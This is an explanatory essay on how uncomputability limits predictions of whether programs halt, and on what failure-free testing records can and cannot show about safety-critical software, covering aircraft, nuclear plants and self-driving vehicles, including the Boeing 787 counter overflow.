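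Ω = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all halting programs p.

If the only halting programs were 0, 10 and 110, Ω would be 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.875. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* explains that the sum can never exceed 1 because no halting program is the beginning of another.

We can approach Ω from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding 2^(−|p|) whenever a program p halts. But no algorithm can compute the first n binary digits of Ω for every n. Suppose one could. We could then run all programs in parallel until our total reached the number given by those n digits, leaving less than 2^(−n) of Ω missing. A program of at most n bits that halted later would add at least 2^(−n), so no such program can halt later. We would then know which programs of up to n bits halt, for every n, which contradicts Turing's theorem.

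The share of N-bit programs that halt also depends on the machine. *Most programs stop quickly or never halt* (Calude and Stay, 2008) points out that this share tends to 0 as N grows if the programs are self-delimiting. On an ordinary universal machine, which can simulate every other machine, the share stays above some positive value, because a fixed share of programs simulate a machine that always halts. *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) proves that for an important class of universal machines the share does not converge as N grows.

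### Calude and Stay's time limit

Someone watching a program also knows that it hasn't halted yet, which changes the chance that it ever will. Calude and Stay illustrate this with a toy machine that has eight 3-bit programs. Two never halt, and the other six halt after 1, 1, 8, 14, 15 and 16 steps. A program chosen at random has a 3/4 chance of halting. If it is still running after 5 steps, the chance is 2/3, because four of the remaining six programs will halt. After 15 steps it is 1/3, and after 16 steps it is 0.

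For every length N, there is a last step at which an N-bit program halts. No algorithm can calculate this step for every N, just as none can calculate every busy beaver number. Calude and Stay therefore look for a time T after which a program is very unlikely to halt. They assume a computable probability distribution ρ over running times. For any k, we can calculate a time T such that the total probability of all later times under ρ is below 2^(−k). They conclude that a program still running at T has less than a 2^(−k) chance of ever halting.

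To get this, we can rearrange the formula for a clean search, writing h for the prior probability that the program halts and measuring the tail probability S(T) in steps:

P(halts | still running at T) = h S(T) / (h S(T) + 1 − h).

If h is at most 1/2, this is below S(T). So waiting until S(T) falls below 2^(−k) is enough, provided that ρ correctly describes when halting programs halt.

The waiting time depends heavily on ρ. For odds of about one in a million (k = 20), a tail of 1/(T + 1) requires about a million steps, while a tail of 1/(1 + log₂ T) requires more than 2^1,048,575. Both tails are computable, so the assumption permits either.

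Calude and Stay also construct a specific distribution. They number the programs and give time i a weight of 2^(−i) divided by the running time of program i, or 0 if that program never halts. The sum of these weights is Υ. Unlike Ω, Υ is computable, because a program that has run for a very long time can add very little to the sum. Dividing every weight by Υ gives a probability distribution, and T then only has to exceed k − ⌊log₂ Υ⌋. If Υ were 1/8, 24 steps would be enough for k = 20, whatever the program's length.

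That is far too short to be true of actual programs. The weight on time i depends on how long program number i runs, not on how many programs halt at time i. The proof bounds the probability that a time drawn from this distribution is later than T. Calude and Stay acknowledge that their assumed distribution may have nothing to do with programs' actual running times.

Choosing a better computable distribution can't fix this for every length. Suppose an algorithm could take any N and k and return a time T after which a fraction smaller than 2^(−k) of the N-bit programs still running would ever halt. There are only 2^N programs of length N, so when k = N, none of those still running at T would ever halt. We could then decide whether any N-bit program halts by running it until T, but no algorithm can decide this for programs of every length.

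### Why late halting times are rare

Calude and Stay support their assumption by showing that late halting times are rare. If an N-bit program halts at time t, a slightly longer program can run it, count its steps and print t. So t has a description of about N bits, however large t is. Most large numbers have no description much shorter than their binary digits. Beyond about 2^(2N), an N-bit program can therefore halt only at times that have such a short description, and these make up a vanishing share of all times.

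For programs of a fixed length, counting gives the same conclusion. There are 2^N programs of N bits, and each halts at most once, so at most 2^N of the first T steps can be halting times. That is a fraction of at most 2^N/T. With N = 50 and T = 2^70, it is less than one step in a million.

This means that a time chosen at random is unlikely to be a halting time, but the program may still halt. A program that counts to 2^1,000 and stops is certain to halt, but at only one time out of more than 2^1,000. An earlier paper by Germano D'Abramo, *Asymptotic behaviour of Turing Machines*, has a similar gap. It shows that the chance of halting at exactly step t is at most proportional to 1/t. But the sum of 1/t from T to 2T is about 0.69 however large T is, so this bound doesn't show that a late halt is unlikely.

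### D'Abramo's derivation

In *Asymptotic behavior and halting probability of Turing Machines*, D'Abramo (2006) tries to derive the distribution of running times from Bayes's rule. He adds a counter to a program so that it prints the number of steps it took. He then asks how long the output of a k-bit program is likely to be.

He begins with the reverse question, which is how likely it is that the shortest program for a random n-bit string has exactly k bits. That program has at most n + c bits, where c is a constant that depends on the programming language. There are 2^(n+c+1) − 2 possible programs of up to this length, and 2^k of them have k bits. Treating all of them as equally likely gives a probability of

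2^k / (2^(n+c+1) − 2).

He then uses Bayes's rule to turn this into a probability for the output's length given the program's length. He finds that a k-bit program prints at least m bits with probability about 2^(−(m+c−k)). For m = k + 50, this is at most about 2^(−50). So D'Abramo concludes that a k-bit program that halts will almost certainly do so within 2^(k+51) steps.

Bayes's rule requires a prior probability for each output length, and D'Abramo's formula in effect gives every length the same prior. No probability distribution can do this, because there are infinitely many lengths. A proper prior that gave more weight to some enormous lengths would give a different result. So D'Abramo, like Calude and Stay, relies on an assumption about running times, though his is harder to see.

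He also sets two conditions, one of which is that the program is certain to halt. So 2^(−50) is a tail probability, the chance that a program that halts would run this long, and we still need h to find the chance that a running program will halt. If h is 1/2, that chance is also about 2^(−50). But if we were so sure the program would halt that 1 − h was 2^(−50), the chance after the same wait would be about 1/2.

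The other condition is that nobody can tell from the code when the program will halt. D'Abramo's own example is a short program that calculates 2^(n+1) − 2, counts up to it and stops. For large n, it runs far beyond its supposed limit. He replies that a probability is of little use when we already know the answer. That is reasonable, but it means the result applies only to someone who doesn't understand the program.

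Even if we accept the result, the 3,484-bit Goldbach program would have to run for 2^(k+51) steps, or about 10^1,064, which is far too long to wait. D'Abramo concedes that his limit has little practical use, and Calude and Stay conclude the same about theirs.

### A prior that favours simple stopping times

D'Abramo's formula treats enormous running times as negligible, but some enormous numbers are easy to specify. The shortest program that prints 10^(10^100) is much shorter than the shortest one that prints a typical thousand-digit number. A short program can also calculate a huge number, count up to it and halt. This is a reason to give more weight to stopping times with short descriptions.

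The simplicity prior gives the time t a weight of 2^(−K(t)), where K(t) is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that prints t. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) recommends weights of this kind as a prior biased towards simple hypotheses. The weights add up to at most 1, because they come from distinct halting programs. (Dividing by their total to make a proper probability distribution only makes each weight larger.)

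*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* states the property we need, which is that a prior of this kind exceeds a constant multiple of every computable prior. To see why, let ρ be any computable prior. A standard code assigns each time t a codeword of about log₂(1/ρ(t)) bits, with no codeword the beginning of another. A program made up of instructions for decoding, followed by the codeword for t, prints t. So K(t) is at most log₂(1/ρ(t)) plus a constant, and therefore

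2^(−K(t)) ≥ c ρ(t),

where c is a positive number that depends on ρ but not on t. For a closely related prior over sequences, *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* gives the constant as 2^(−K(ρ)), up to a fixed factor, so it is larger when ρ is simpler.

We can now show how slowly the tail falls. Let g be any computable function that decreases from 1 at T = 0 towards 0, as slowly as you like. Its square root does the same. Take the computable prior that gives time t a probability of √g(t − 1) − √g(t). Adding these up over all times after T gives exactly √g(T). The tail S(T) of the simplicity prior is at least c times as large, so

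S(T) ≥ c √g(T) = g(T) × c/√g(T).

The last factor grows without limit, so S(T) eventually stays above g(T). The tail therefore falls more slowly than any computable function that decreases to 0, including the double logarithmic tail from the Goldbach table.

It follows that no algorithm can take an arbitrary level of confidence and return a long enough waiting time. Suppose an algorithm could take any k and return a time W(k) after which the tail is below 2^(−k). A program containing that algorithm and the number k could print W(k) + 1. Writing k in self-delimiting form takes about 2 log₂ k bits, so for large k the whole program is shorter than k bits. Then W(k) + 1 alone has a weight above 2^(−k), which contradicts the bound on the whole tail after W(k).

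The halting times of random programs have the same property, whichever prior we prefer. Suppose we produce a self-delimiting program by tossing coins, as in the definition of Ω, and can calculate, for every k, a time after which the probability of a later halt is below 2^(−k). We could then run every program until that time and add up the probabilities of those that had halted. Only finitely many programs would matter, because the computer can read only so many bits in that time. The sum would be within 2^(−k) of Ω, so we could compute Ω to any precision, which is impossible because Ω is uncomputable. Bienvenu and colleagues use the busy beaver function, which also grows too fast to compute, to describe the share of halting programs that take a very long time.

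Calude and Stay say that the choice of distribution doesn't matter very much in the limit, because long times are rare under all of them. Every tail does tend to 0, but the choice determines how long we have to wait. (The halting theorems of logical induction don't conflict with this, because they never say by what day a credence will be close to its limit.)

### The five-state machines

Measuring running times is one way to avoid choosing a prior. According to *Computable Model Discovery and High-Level-Programming Approximations to Algorithmic Complexity* (2021), Calude and Monica Dumitrescu later built a model of the halting probability from the running times of a finite set of programs. The best data of this kind come from the search for BB(5), because we know whether each machine in that search halts.

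In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. The best machine from a competition six years earlier had run for 134,467. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had determined BB(4), predicted that nobody would ever prove that no five-state machine runs longer before halting. In 2024 mxdys, a contributor to the bbchallenge project, completed a proof of this in the proof assistant Coq.

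There are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill in a five-state machine's table of instructions. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* explains how the proof reduces these to 181,385,789 machines. The proof fills in an instruction only when a machine first reaches it, and treats machines that differ only in the names of their states as the same machine. Of the machines on this list, 48,379,894 halt and 133,005,895 never do. The last two columns below follow from the paper's counts.

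| Steps already run | Machines still running | Of these, will halt | Chance of halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 181,385,789 | 48,379,894 | 26.7 per cent |
| 130 | 133,018,354 | 12,459 | 1 in 10,700 |
| 4,100 | 133,006,078 | 183 | 1 in 727,000 |
| 47,176,870 | 133,005,895 | 0 | 0 |

Of the machines that halt, 99.97 per cent do so within 130 steps, and only 183 run for more than 4,100. This fits the title of Calude and Stay's paper, "Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt", very well.

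The figures for short runs are a poor guide to the longest one. Between 130 and 4,100 steps, the number of machines still to halt falls by a factor of 68, while the time rises by a factor of about 32. Extrapolating that trend gives an expected number of only about 0.002 machines that last as long as the champion, or odds of about 500 to 1 against such a machine.

The share of machines that halt also gives little information about the longest run. The share is 31 per cent for machines with two states, 33 for three, 29 for four and 27 for five, while the longest runs are 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870 steps. With six states, at least one machine halts after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. This number is a tower of twos (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height is equal to a tower of 65,536 twos.

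That six-state machine is strong evidence against D'Abramo's formula. A six-state table takes about 56 bits to write down, so under the formula such a machine should almost certainly halt within 2^107 steps if it halts at all. The probability of a run of 2↑↑↑5 steps is so small that we shouldn't expect to find even one among all 2^56 tables. This remains true if we allow thousands of extra bits for a program to simulate the table. But the simplicity prior can easily accommodate such a machine, because the machine itself is a short description of its running time.

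Proof, rather than waiting, established that the other 133 million five-state machines never halt. Most of them repeat the same steps forever, either in one place or while moving along the tape, and the proof's loop test identified 126,994,099 of them. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of these, Skelet #1, runs for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a cycle of 8,468,569,863 steps. No computer could have reached that cycle one step at a time. In October 2026, Dos Santos and colleagues still listed some six-state machines as unclassified.

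### A search program is not a random string

The main objection to all these population figures is that a mathematician who writes a program to search for a counterexample doesn't choose its bits at random, so the program may be very unlike most others of its length. The five-state data show how much this can matter.

Most five-state machines that run for a long time are stuck in a loop, but a Goldbach search is not, because its n keeps growing. If we therefore exclude every machine that the loop test caught, the chance that a machine still running after 4,100 steps will halt rises 22-fold, from 1 in 727,000 to about 1 in 33,000. We could narrow the class further, for example to machines that do arithmetic or test numbers for primality, but we would soon run out of comparable machines whose behaviour we know.

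Even the class of all five-state machines can be counted in different ways. If a machine's first instruction keeps it in its starting state, it moves in one direction along the blank tape forever. Four of the 21 possible first instructions do this, so 19 per cent of all 16.7 trillion tables run forever in this way. On the list of 181 million, these tables count as only two machines. A random table and a random entry from the list therefore have different chances of halting, and nothing about Goldbach's conjecture is a reason to use one chance rather than the other.

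Like the population, a program's length isn't fixed. D'Abramo's limit is about 10^1,064 steps for the 3,484-bit program that tests Goldbach's conjecture, but it would be about 10^116 for the 25-state machine, which tests the same conjecture with a table of about 333 bits. Calude and Stay describe a universal machine on which the one-bit program "1" tests the Riemann hypothesis. They also note that a machine's designer can make each step do an enormous amount of work or hardly any. They recommend an "honest" machine whose steps do neither, but they don't define honesty precisely enough to determine a number.

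Suppose we add a line to the Goldbach program that makes it halt when n reaches 10^100. The new program is almost the same length as the original, and on any real computer both will still be running when we give up. A method that uses only length and running time must therefore give them almost the same chance of halting, even though the new program is certain to halt and the original halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false.

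D'Abramo's exemption for programs we understand covers the new program, because we can see from its code that it will halt, but not the original, because nobody can tell from the code whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. Still, the counts of prime pairs closely match the random model's predictions. A population figure leaves out this evidence, which bears directly on whether the original will halt.

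A population figure is most useful for a program that nobody has analysed. When Antihydra was first found, it was one of about 33 billion six-state machines on a similar list, and the record of other small machines was a reasonable starting point. Once people had worked out its rule, they could replace that record with the random-walk estimate. Someone who writes a Goldbach search knows what the program does before running it, so a population figure is never the best estimate.

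## What a failure-free test record says about future failures

The software that flies an aircraft is too complicated for anyone to see from its code that it will always behave correctly, so engineers also test it. They want to claim that the program never enters a dangerous state, whatever inputs it receives. Like Goldbach's conjecture, this claim covers every case, so a single counterexample would refute it, and testing is a search for one.

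The Goldbach program checks even numbers in order, so the numbers it hasn't reached are all larger than the ones it has. A software tester can instead draw inputs at random, with the same frequencies as in actual use. The untested inputs then don't differ systematically from the tested ones. The calculations below assume this, so they fail if conditions change or an attacker chooses the inputs.

In 1993 the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software doesn't wear out as hardware does. A program is either correct or incorrect from the start, and its failures look random because its inputs vary unpredictably. We can therefore give a program a failure rate q, the probability that it fails on a randomly chosen use. A program with no relevant fault has q = 0.

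### The 3/n bound

Suppose a program has probability q of failing on each use, and it passes n independent tests. The probability of passing them all is (1 − q)ⁿ, or about e^(−nq). This equals 5 per cent when nq is the natural logarithm of 20, almost exactly 3. So if q were above 3/n, the program would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing every test. Statisticians call 3/n the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is one failure in 1,000 uses.

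The classical bound measures how severely the tests would have challenged an unreliable system. It is easily misread as a 95 per cent probability that q is below 3/n, but that probability also depends on what we believed before the tests. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the two ideas are radically different.

For a system that runs continuously, we can count hours instead of tests. Civil aviation's best-known requirement is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini calculate that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Since an aircraft has many critical systems, they don't consider the requirement unreasonable. But to get a 95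 per cent bound of 10⁻⁹ per hour, engineers would need 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would reduce this to about 340 years.

Butler and Finelli reach a similar result by asking how long a tester would wait for the first failure. They take a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing, and a tester running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. They add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies because such systems are so expensive.

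### An even chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation. They let λ be the number of failures per hour and begin by treating every value of λ from 0 upwards as equally likely. (Since λ has no upper limit, this isn't a proper probability distribution, but it becomes one after any period of use.) A program with rate λ survives t₀ hours with probability e^(−λt₀), so after t₀ clean hours the posterior density is t₀e^(−λt₀). The probability of surviving another t hours is then

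∫ t₀e^(−λt₀) e^(−λt) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t), with the integral taken from 0 to infinity.

When t equals t₀, this probability is 1/2, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for 1,000 more. Its chance of running for another million hours without failure is about one in 1,000. This is the continuous version of Laplace's rule of succession.

A more favourable prior gives a more favourable forecast, but most of the forecast then comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini ask what someone would have to believe to give a program an even chance of running for a million hours without failure after a failure-free test of 1,000 hours. In one of their examples, the person already gives this a probability of 0.458 before the test, and the test raises it only to 0.5.

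### Other ways to make up the missing hours

Testers normally fix each fault they find, so the program improves. Reliability growth models extrapolate from this improvement. Butler and Finelli apply such a model to six experimental programs. In the first, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after one repair to 0.08 per cent after six. If a flight-control program handles ten inputs a second and must have at most a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its chance of failure per input must be no more than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the trend continued, the tester would have to remove 23 faults, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

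Faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves the program less. In the large systems that Littlewood and Strigini mention, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so failure-free hours from before the repair are weaker evidence about the repaired program.

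Faster testing helps with systems that act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input an hour would need about 32 years of testing, compared with 1.14 million years for one that receives ten a second. However, slower systems usually need longer for each input, and testers also need a way to check whether each answer was right.

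Another approach is to have separate teams write two versions of a program, so that one can work when the other fails. If each fails once in 1,000 uses and the failures are independent, both will fail once in a million. But inputs that one team finds hard are likely to be hard for the other. Suppose one input in 100 is hard, and each version independently fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and never on the others. Each version still fails once in 1,000 uses, but both fail once in 10,000, 100 times as often as if all their failures were independent. Experiments have confirmed that separately written versions do not fail independently.

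Both 1993 papers conclude that testing can't establish ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini also doubt that any combination of the evidence then available would be enough. A program might well meet the 10⁻⁹ target, but its makers wouldn't know until it had been in use for a very long time. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing systems that don't need such reliable software, and cite a British guideline that nuclear safety assessments should never assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per use for critical software.

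### A program that may have no fault

Under a smooth prior on the failure rate, the program is certain to fail eventually, no matter how many tests it has passed. As with mathematical generalisations, the remedy is to assign a positive prior probability to the claim that the program never fails.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call a program perfect if it will never have a critical failure, however long it is used. A perfect program may still have other faults, such as a misspelt menu. Let p be the prior probability of perfection, and suppose that if the program is faulty it fails with probability q on each use. After n clean tests,

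P(perfect | n clean tests) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ).

This is the formula for a clean Goldbach search, with (1 − q)ⁿ as the tail probability. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, use "testability" to mean how likely a faulty program is to fail when tested. A clean record is strong evidence of perfection only if testability is high.

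Suppose the probability that a program is perfect was 0.5 before testing, and the program has passed 100,000 tests. If a faulty version would fail once in 10,000 uses, its chance of passing them all was about e^(−10), and the probability of perfection rises to 0.99995. If a faulty version would fail only once in 10 million uses, its chance of passing them all was about 99 per cent, and the probability of perfection rises only to 0.5025.

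The second result is less alarming if the program has a short working life. The chance of a failure in the next 100,000 uses is about 0.4975 × 0.01, or 0.5 per cent. Over the next 100 million uses it is nearly 50 per cent, because even a fault that rare would almost certainly cause a failure over that many uses. So the same test record could justify installing the program in one machine but not across a large fleet.

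### The worst prior an assessor will allow

Nobody knows q for a hypothetical faulty version. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) doubt that experts can supply a full distribution for it. People learn to judge probabilities well when they make many forecasts and soon find out the results, as weather forecasters do. Software experts see few comparable products and rarely learn their true failure rates.

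In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what they can defend, here the value of p, rather than a full distribution, and then uses whichever prior consistent with it gives the worst forecast. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that for this problem the worst prior gives every faulty version the same failure rate. A mixture of rates would give a better forecast because the tests would tend to catch the faulty versions that fail more often, and those that survived would have a lower failure rate than the average faulty version.

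To find the worst rate, let x be the chance that a faulty program passes the n tests. With p = 0.5, the probability that the next n uses are also free of failures is

(1 + x²)/(1 + x).

The forecast is close to 1 when x is near 0, because a faulty program would almost certainly have failed already, and when x is near 1, because a faulty program will hardly ever fail. It is lowest, at 0.828, when x = √2 − 1. For 100,000 tests, this value of x corresponds to a fault that causes a failure about once in 113,000 uses, which could easily escape the tests and still cause a failure soon.

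So if a car maker gives a safety system an even chance of being perfect, and its fleet drives for a year without a failure of that system, there is at least an 83 per cent chance that a fleet of the same size will have no failure next year. The same method gives these minimum probabilities for longer and shorter periods:

| Future uses compared with clean tests | Prior of perfection 0.5 | Prior of perfection 0.9 |
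|---|---|---|
| One tenth as many | 0.974 | 0.996 |
| The same number | 0.828 | 0.974 |
| 10 times as many | 0.596 | 0.927 |
| 100 times as many | 0.516 | 0.905 |

The predicted chance of running without failure never falls below the prior probability that the program is perfect, however long the program runs, because a perfect program never fails. With the uniform prior on λ, the chance of running without failure for 100 times as long as the test was only 1/101.

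Priors that sound cautious can be dangerously optimistic. An assessor might assume that if the program is faulty, every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, which means a faulty program fails on half its uses on average. Such a bad program would fail almost at once, so a short clean record rules out most of the faulty possibilities. If the prior probability of a fault is 0.5, then after 100,000 clean tests this assumption gives only a 5 in a million chance of a failure in the next 100,000 uses, whereas the worst assumption about failure rates gives 17 per cent.

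The worst prior also depends on the question. At the failure rate that is worst for the next n uses, the tests raise the probability of perfection from 0.5 to 0.71. Strigini and Povyakalo warn against treating such a figure as conservative. If the fault were much rarer, the same tests would leave the probability of perfection close to 0.5. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method by finding the worst forecast across a collection of inference problems.

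### A simple backup

A probability of perfection is easiest to defend for a small program. Littlewood and Rushby developed their argument from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The system's main channel has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought they could plausibly claim it had no faults. The second channel is much simpler and uses no software. Either channel can shut the reactor down, so a dangerous failure requires both to fail.

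Let a be the probability that the complicated channel fails when the reactor needs to shut down, and b the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume, very cautiously, that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complicated one does. The system then fails with probability at most a × b.

We can multiply a and b because whether the simple channel is perfect doesn't vary from one input to the next. If we know a and b, learning that the complicated channel has failed on a particular input doesn't change the probability that the simple one contains a fault. We couldn't multiply the failure probabilities of two ordinary programs in this way, because a failure of one suggests that the input is hard, which makes a failure of the other more likely.

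An assessor doesn't know a and b exactly, and a reason to doubt one may also be a reason to doubt the other. For example, both channels might rest on the same misunderstanding of what the reactor needs. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a separate probability, c, that a shared mistake makes the whole system fail. With c = 10⁻⁵, a = 10⁻³ and b = 10⁻², the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. More testing of the complicated channel or a better proof about the simple one would not reduce the half that comes from shared mistakes.

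### Where the prior could come from

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources for a probability of perfection, the record of earlier products that the same organisation made in the same way and the record of the checking methods. If we know roughly how many faults a program of this kind has before checking, and what share of them the checks catch, we can estimate the chance that none are left. Littlewood and Rushby add a third source, formal proof that the code meets a precise specification, and consider a probability of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a suitable program. They admit that nobody yet has experience assessing such probabilities. Even a valid proof doesn't establish perfection, because the specification may be wrong.

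The track record of a development method is usually too short to support a strong prior. Littlewood and Strigini apply the rule of succession to such a record. If a method has produced 20 successful programs out of 20, the probability that the next will succeed is 21/22, or about 95 per cent. This calculation assumes the new program is similar to the old ones, and software engineers have no good measure of similarity.

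It is also hard to know that the earlier programs were perfect, because they may have had faults too rare to show up. Strigini and Povyakalo reply that an assessor can replace perfection with a failure rate very close to 0. If that rate is low enough for the period in question, the forecast hardly changes. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, make the same substitution for the two-channel system, calling the simple channel "quasi-perfect".

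Some critics find the approach fragile, because a single failure reduces the probability of perfection to 0. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage. When people believe a program is almost faultless and it fails, they normally take it out of service until they understand why. The repaired program is a new program, so it needs a new prior.

In practice, a system that is probably perfect can still be unacceptably risky. Suppose an aircraft system has a 90 per cent chance of being perfect but would fail on one flight in 100 if it were not. The chance of failure on its first flight is 1 in 1,000, which no passenger would accept. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore want separate evidence that even a faulty version would rarely fail. This evidence has to show that the risk is low during the early flights, not that the failure rate is as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour. Each flight without a failure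 then strengthens the case for the later ones.

Standards bodies have been wary of quantifying software reliability. Littlewood and Strigini quote aviation guidance that sets no target for the probability of software errors because the available methods did not give trustworthy results. The sceptical *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends probabilistic testing while recognising that it can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Standards bodies mostly ask for good development practices instead. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed an experiment to test whether following such practices justifies confidence that a program has no faults. Until there is good evidence of this kind, the prior is mostly expert judgement, and conservative inference can't correct a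 value of p that is too high.

### Self-driving vehicles

Self-driving vehicles are a difficult case because they depend on machine learning, and engineers can't yet prove that a machine-learning design is correct. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) argue that strong evidence of safety from before the road tests can reduce the mileage needed. For example, conventional checks may work for a simple subsystem that brings the vehicle to a safe stop, even if they don't work for the rest of the vehicle.

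In the 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for a confidence θ that the vehicle already meets a demanding engineering goal, a failure rate of at most ε per mile. They then find the worst prior that fits this. If the road tests are clean, the worst prior puts the good vehicles exactly at ε and the bad ones just above the rate r that the assessor wants to rule out. To become confident to degree C that the rate is no higher than r, the assessor needs about

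ln[ C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ) ] / (r − ε)

clean miles. Suppose r is one fatal accident per 100 million miles, ε is 100 times lower and C is 95 per cent.

| Confidence before road testing | Miles needed without a fatal accident |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 519 million |
| 0.5 | 297 million |
| 0.9 | 75 million |

The classical 3/n bound requires 300 million miles whatever the assessor already believes. That is more than someone with good evidence that the vehicle is safe should need, and too few for someone with good reason to doubt it.

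The method also covers records with a few accidents, but even one can greatly reduce confidence. Suppose θ is 0.9 and the vehicles have one fatal accident in their first 100 million miles. If the assessor assumes only that the true rate is at least 10⁻¹⁵, the worst prior puts all the good vehicles at that rate, where a fatal accident would be nearly impossible. Confidence that the rate is at most r then falls from 0.9 to about 2 in a million, even though we would expect about one accident in that distance from a vehicle at the limit r. The drop comes mainly from how little the assessor assumed about the good vehicles. Someone who could defend a higher minimum rate would lose less confidence.

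Manufacturers also record disengagements, when a human driver takes over, which are much more common than accidents. The 2019 paper fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's data and found the models potentially useful for planning tests. But Zhao and colleagues warn against basing safety claims on the decline in disengagements.

Recent work deals with vehicles whose software changes every few months. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) reports that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues have worked out how much of an old version's failure-free record can count towards a new one, if the assessor has reason to think the change was an improvement. Bishop and colleagues propose "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys its vehicles in stages and uses the failure-free record from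 each stage to justify the next. Small stages help, as the first row of the earlier table shows. If the prior probability that the software is perfect is 50 per cent, a company that adds a tenth to its total experience has at least a 97.4 per cent chance of completing that stage without a failure. The risk of failure still accumulates over many stages, and in the worst case approaches 50 per cent.

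Salako and Muhammad study records that contain too little detail. Their example is a monitor that decides whether to let a vehicle carry out its planned move or to intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger, and a log that records only "failure" doesn't distinguish the two. They show that even an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

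Even with a better log, if the monitor brakes and nothing happens, somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking to judge whether it was right. The decisions are also far from independent. In one illustration, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions with two failures of each kind. At ten decisions a second, that is only 83 minutes of driving, and many of the decisions would concern the same car ahead. Salako and Muhammad accept that independence is at best an approximation here, and recommend checking how much a safety claim depends on that assumption.

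## Why a high probability is not a safety guarantee

The reliability calculations in the last section assume that future uses will resemble past ones and that the reasoning contains no mistakes. Either assumption can be false even if the program has passed every test. A safety guarantee is a claim that, under stated assumptions, a specific bad event can't happen or has at most a given probability. A credence of 0.999 that a program is safe may depend on assumptions that nobody has stated or checked.

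### A counter that overflows on day 248

In 2015 Boeing told the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about a fault that had come up in laboratory testing of its 787 airliner. According to the FAA's directive in the Federal Register (2015), each of the four main generator control units contains a software counter that overflows after 248 days of continuous power. The unit then goes into a failsafe mode. If the crew had switched on all four units together, the aircraft would lose all its alternating current at once, even in flight, and the pilots could lose control. (The directive doesn't give the counter's size, but one that counted hundredths of a second up to 2³¹ would overflow after 248.6 days.)

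Suppose engineers had run 1,000 of these units for 200 days each without a failure. That is 4.8 million hours, and the 3/n bound would put the failure rate below about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Every unit would still fail on day 248. The bound assumes that a unit is no more likely to fail late in a run than early, so hours from different units can be added together. Here only the length of the longest run mattered, because a faulty unit was certain to pass any test shorter than 248 days.

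Backups of the same design don't help, because units that start together have counters at the same value and so fail together. The chance of four units all failing in the same hour would be about 10⁻²⁵ only if they failed independently at the rate given by the bound.

The FAA ordered airlines to switch off the power at least once every 120 days, which keeps every run well short of the overflow. Three years later, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced that order with a requirement to install new software.

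### Inputs chosen by an attacker or an optimiser

A bad input that turns up once in a trillion random uses hardly matters if nobody is looking for it, but an attacker who knows the input can send it every time. The risk then depends on whether a bad input exists and whether somebody can find it, and has little to do with how often it turns up in ordinary use.

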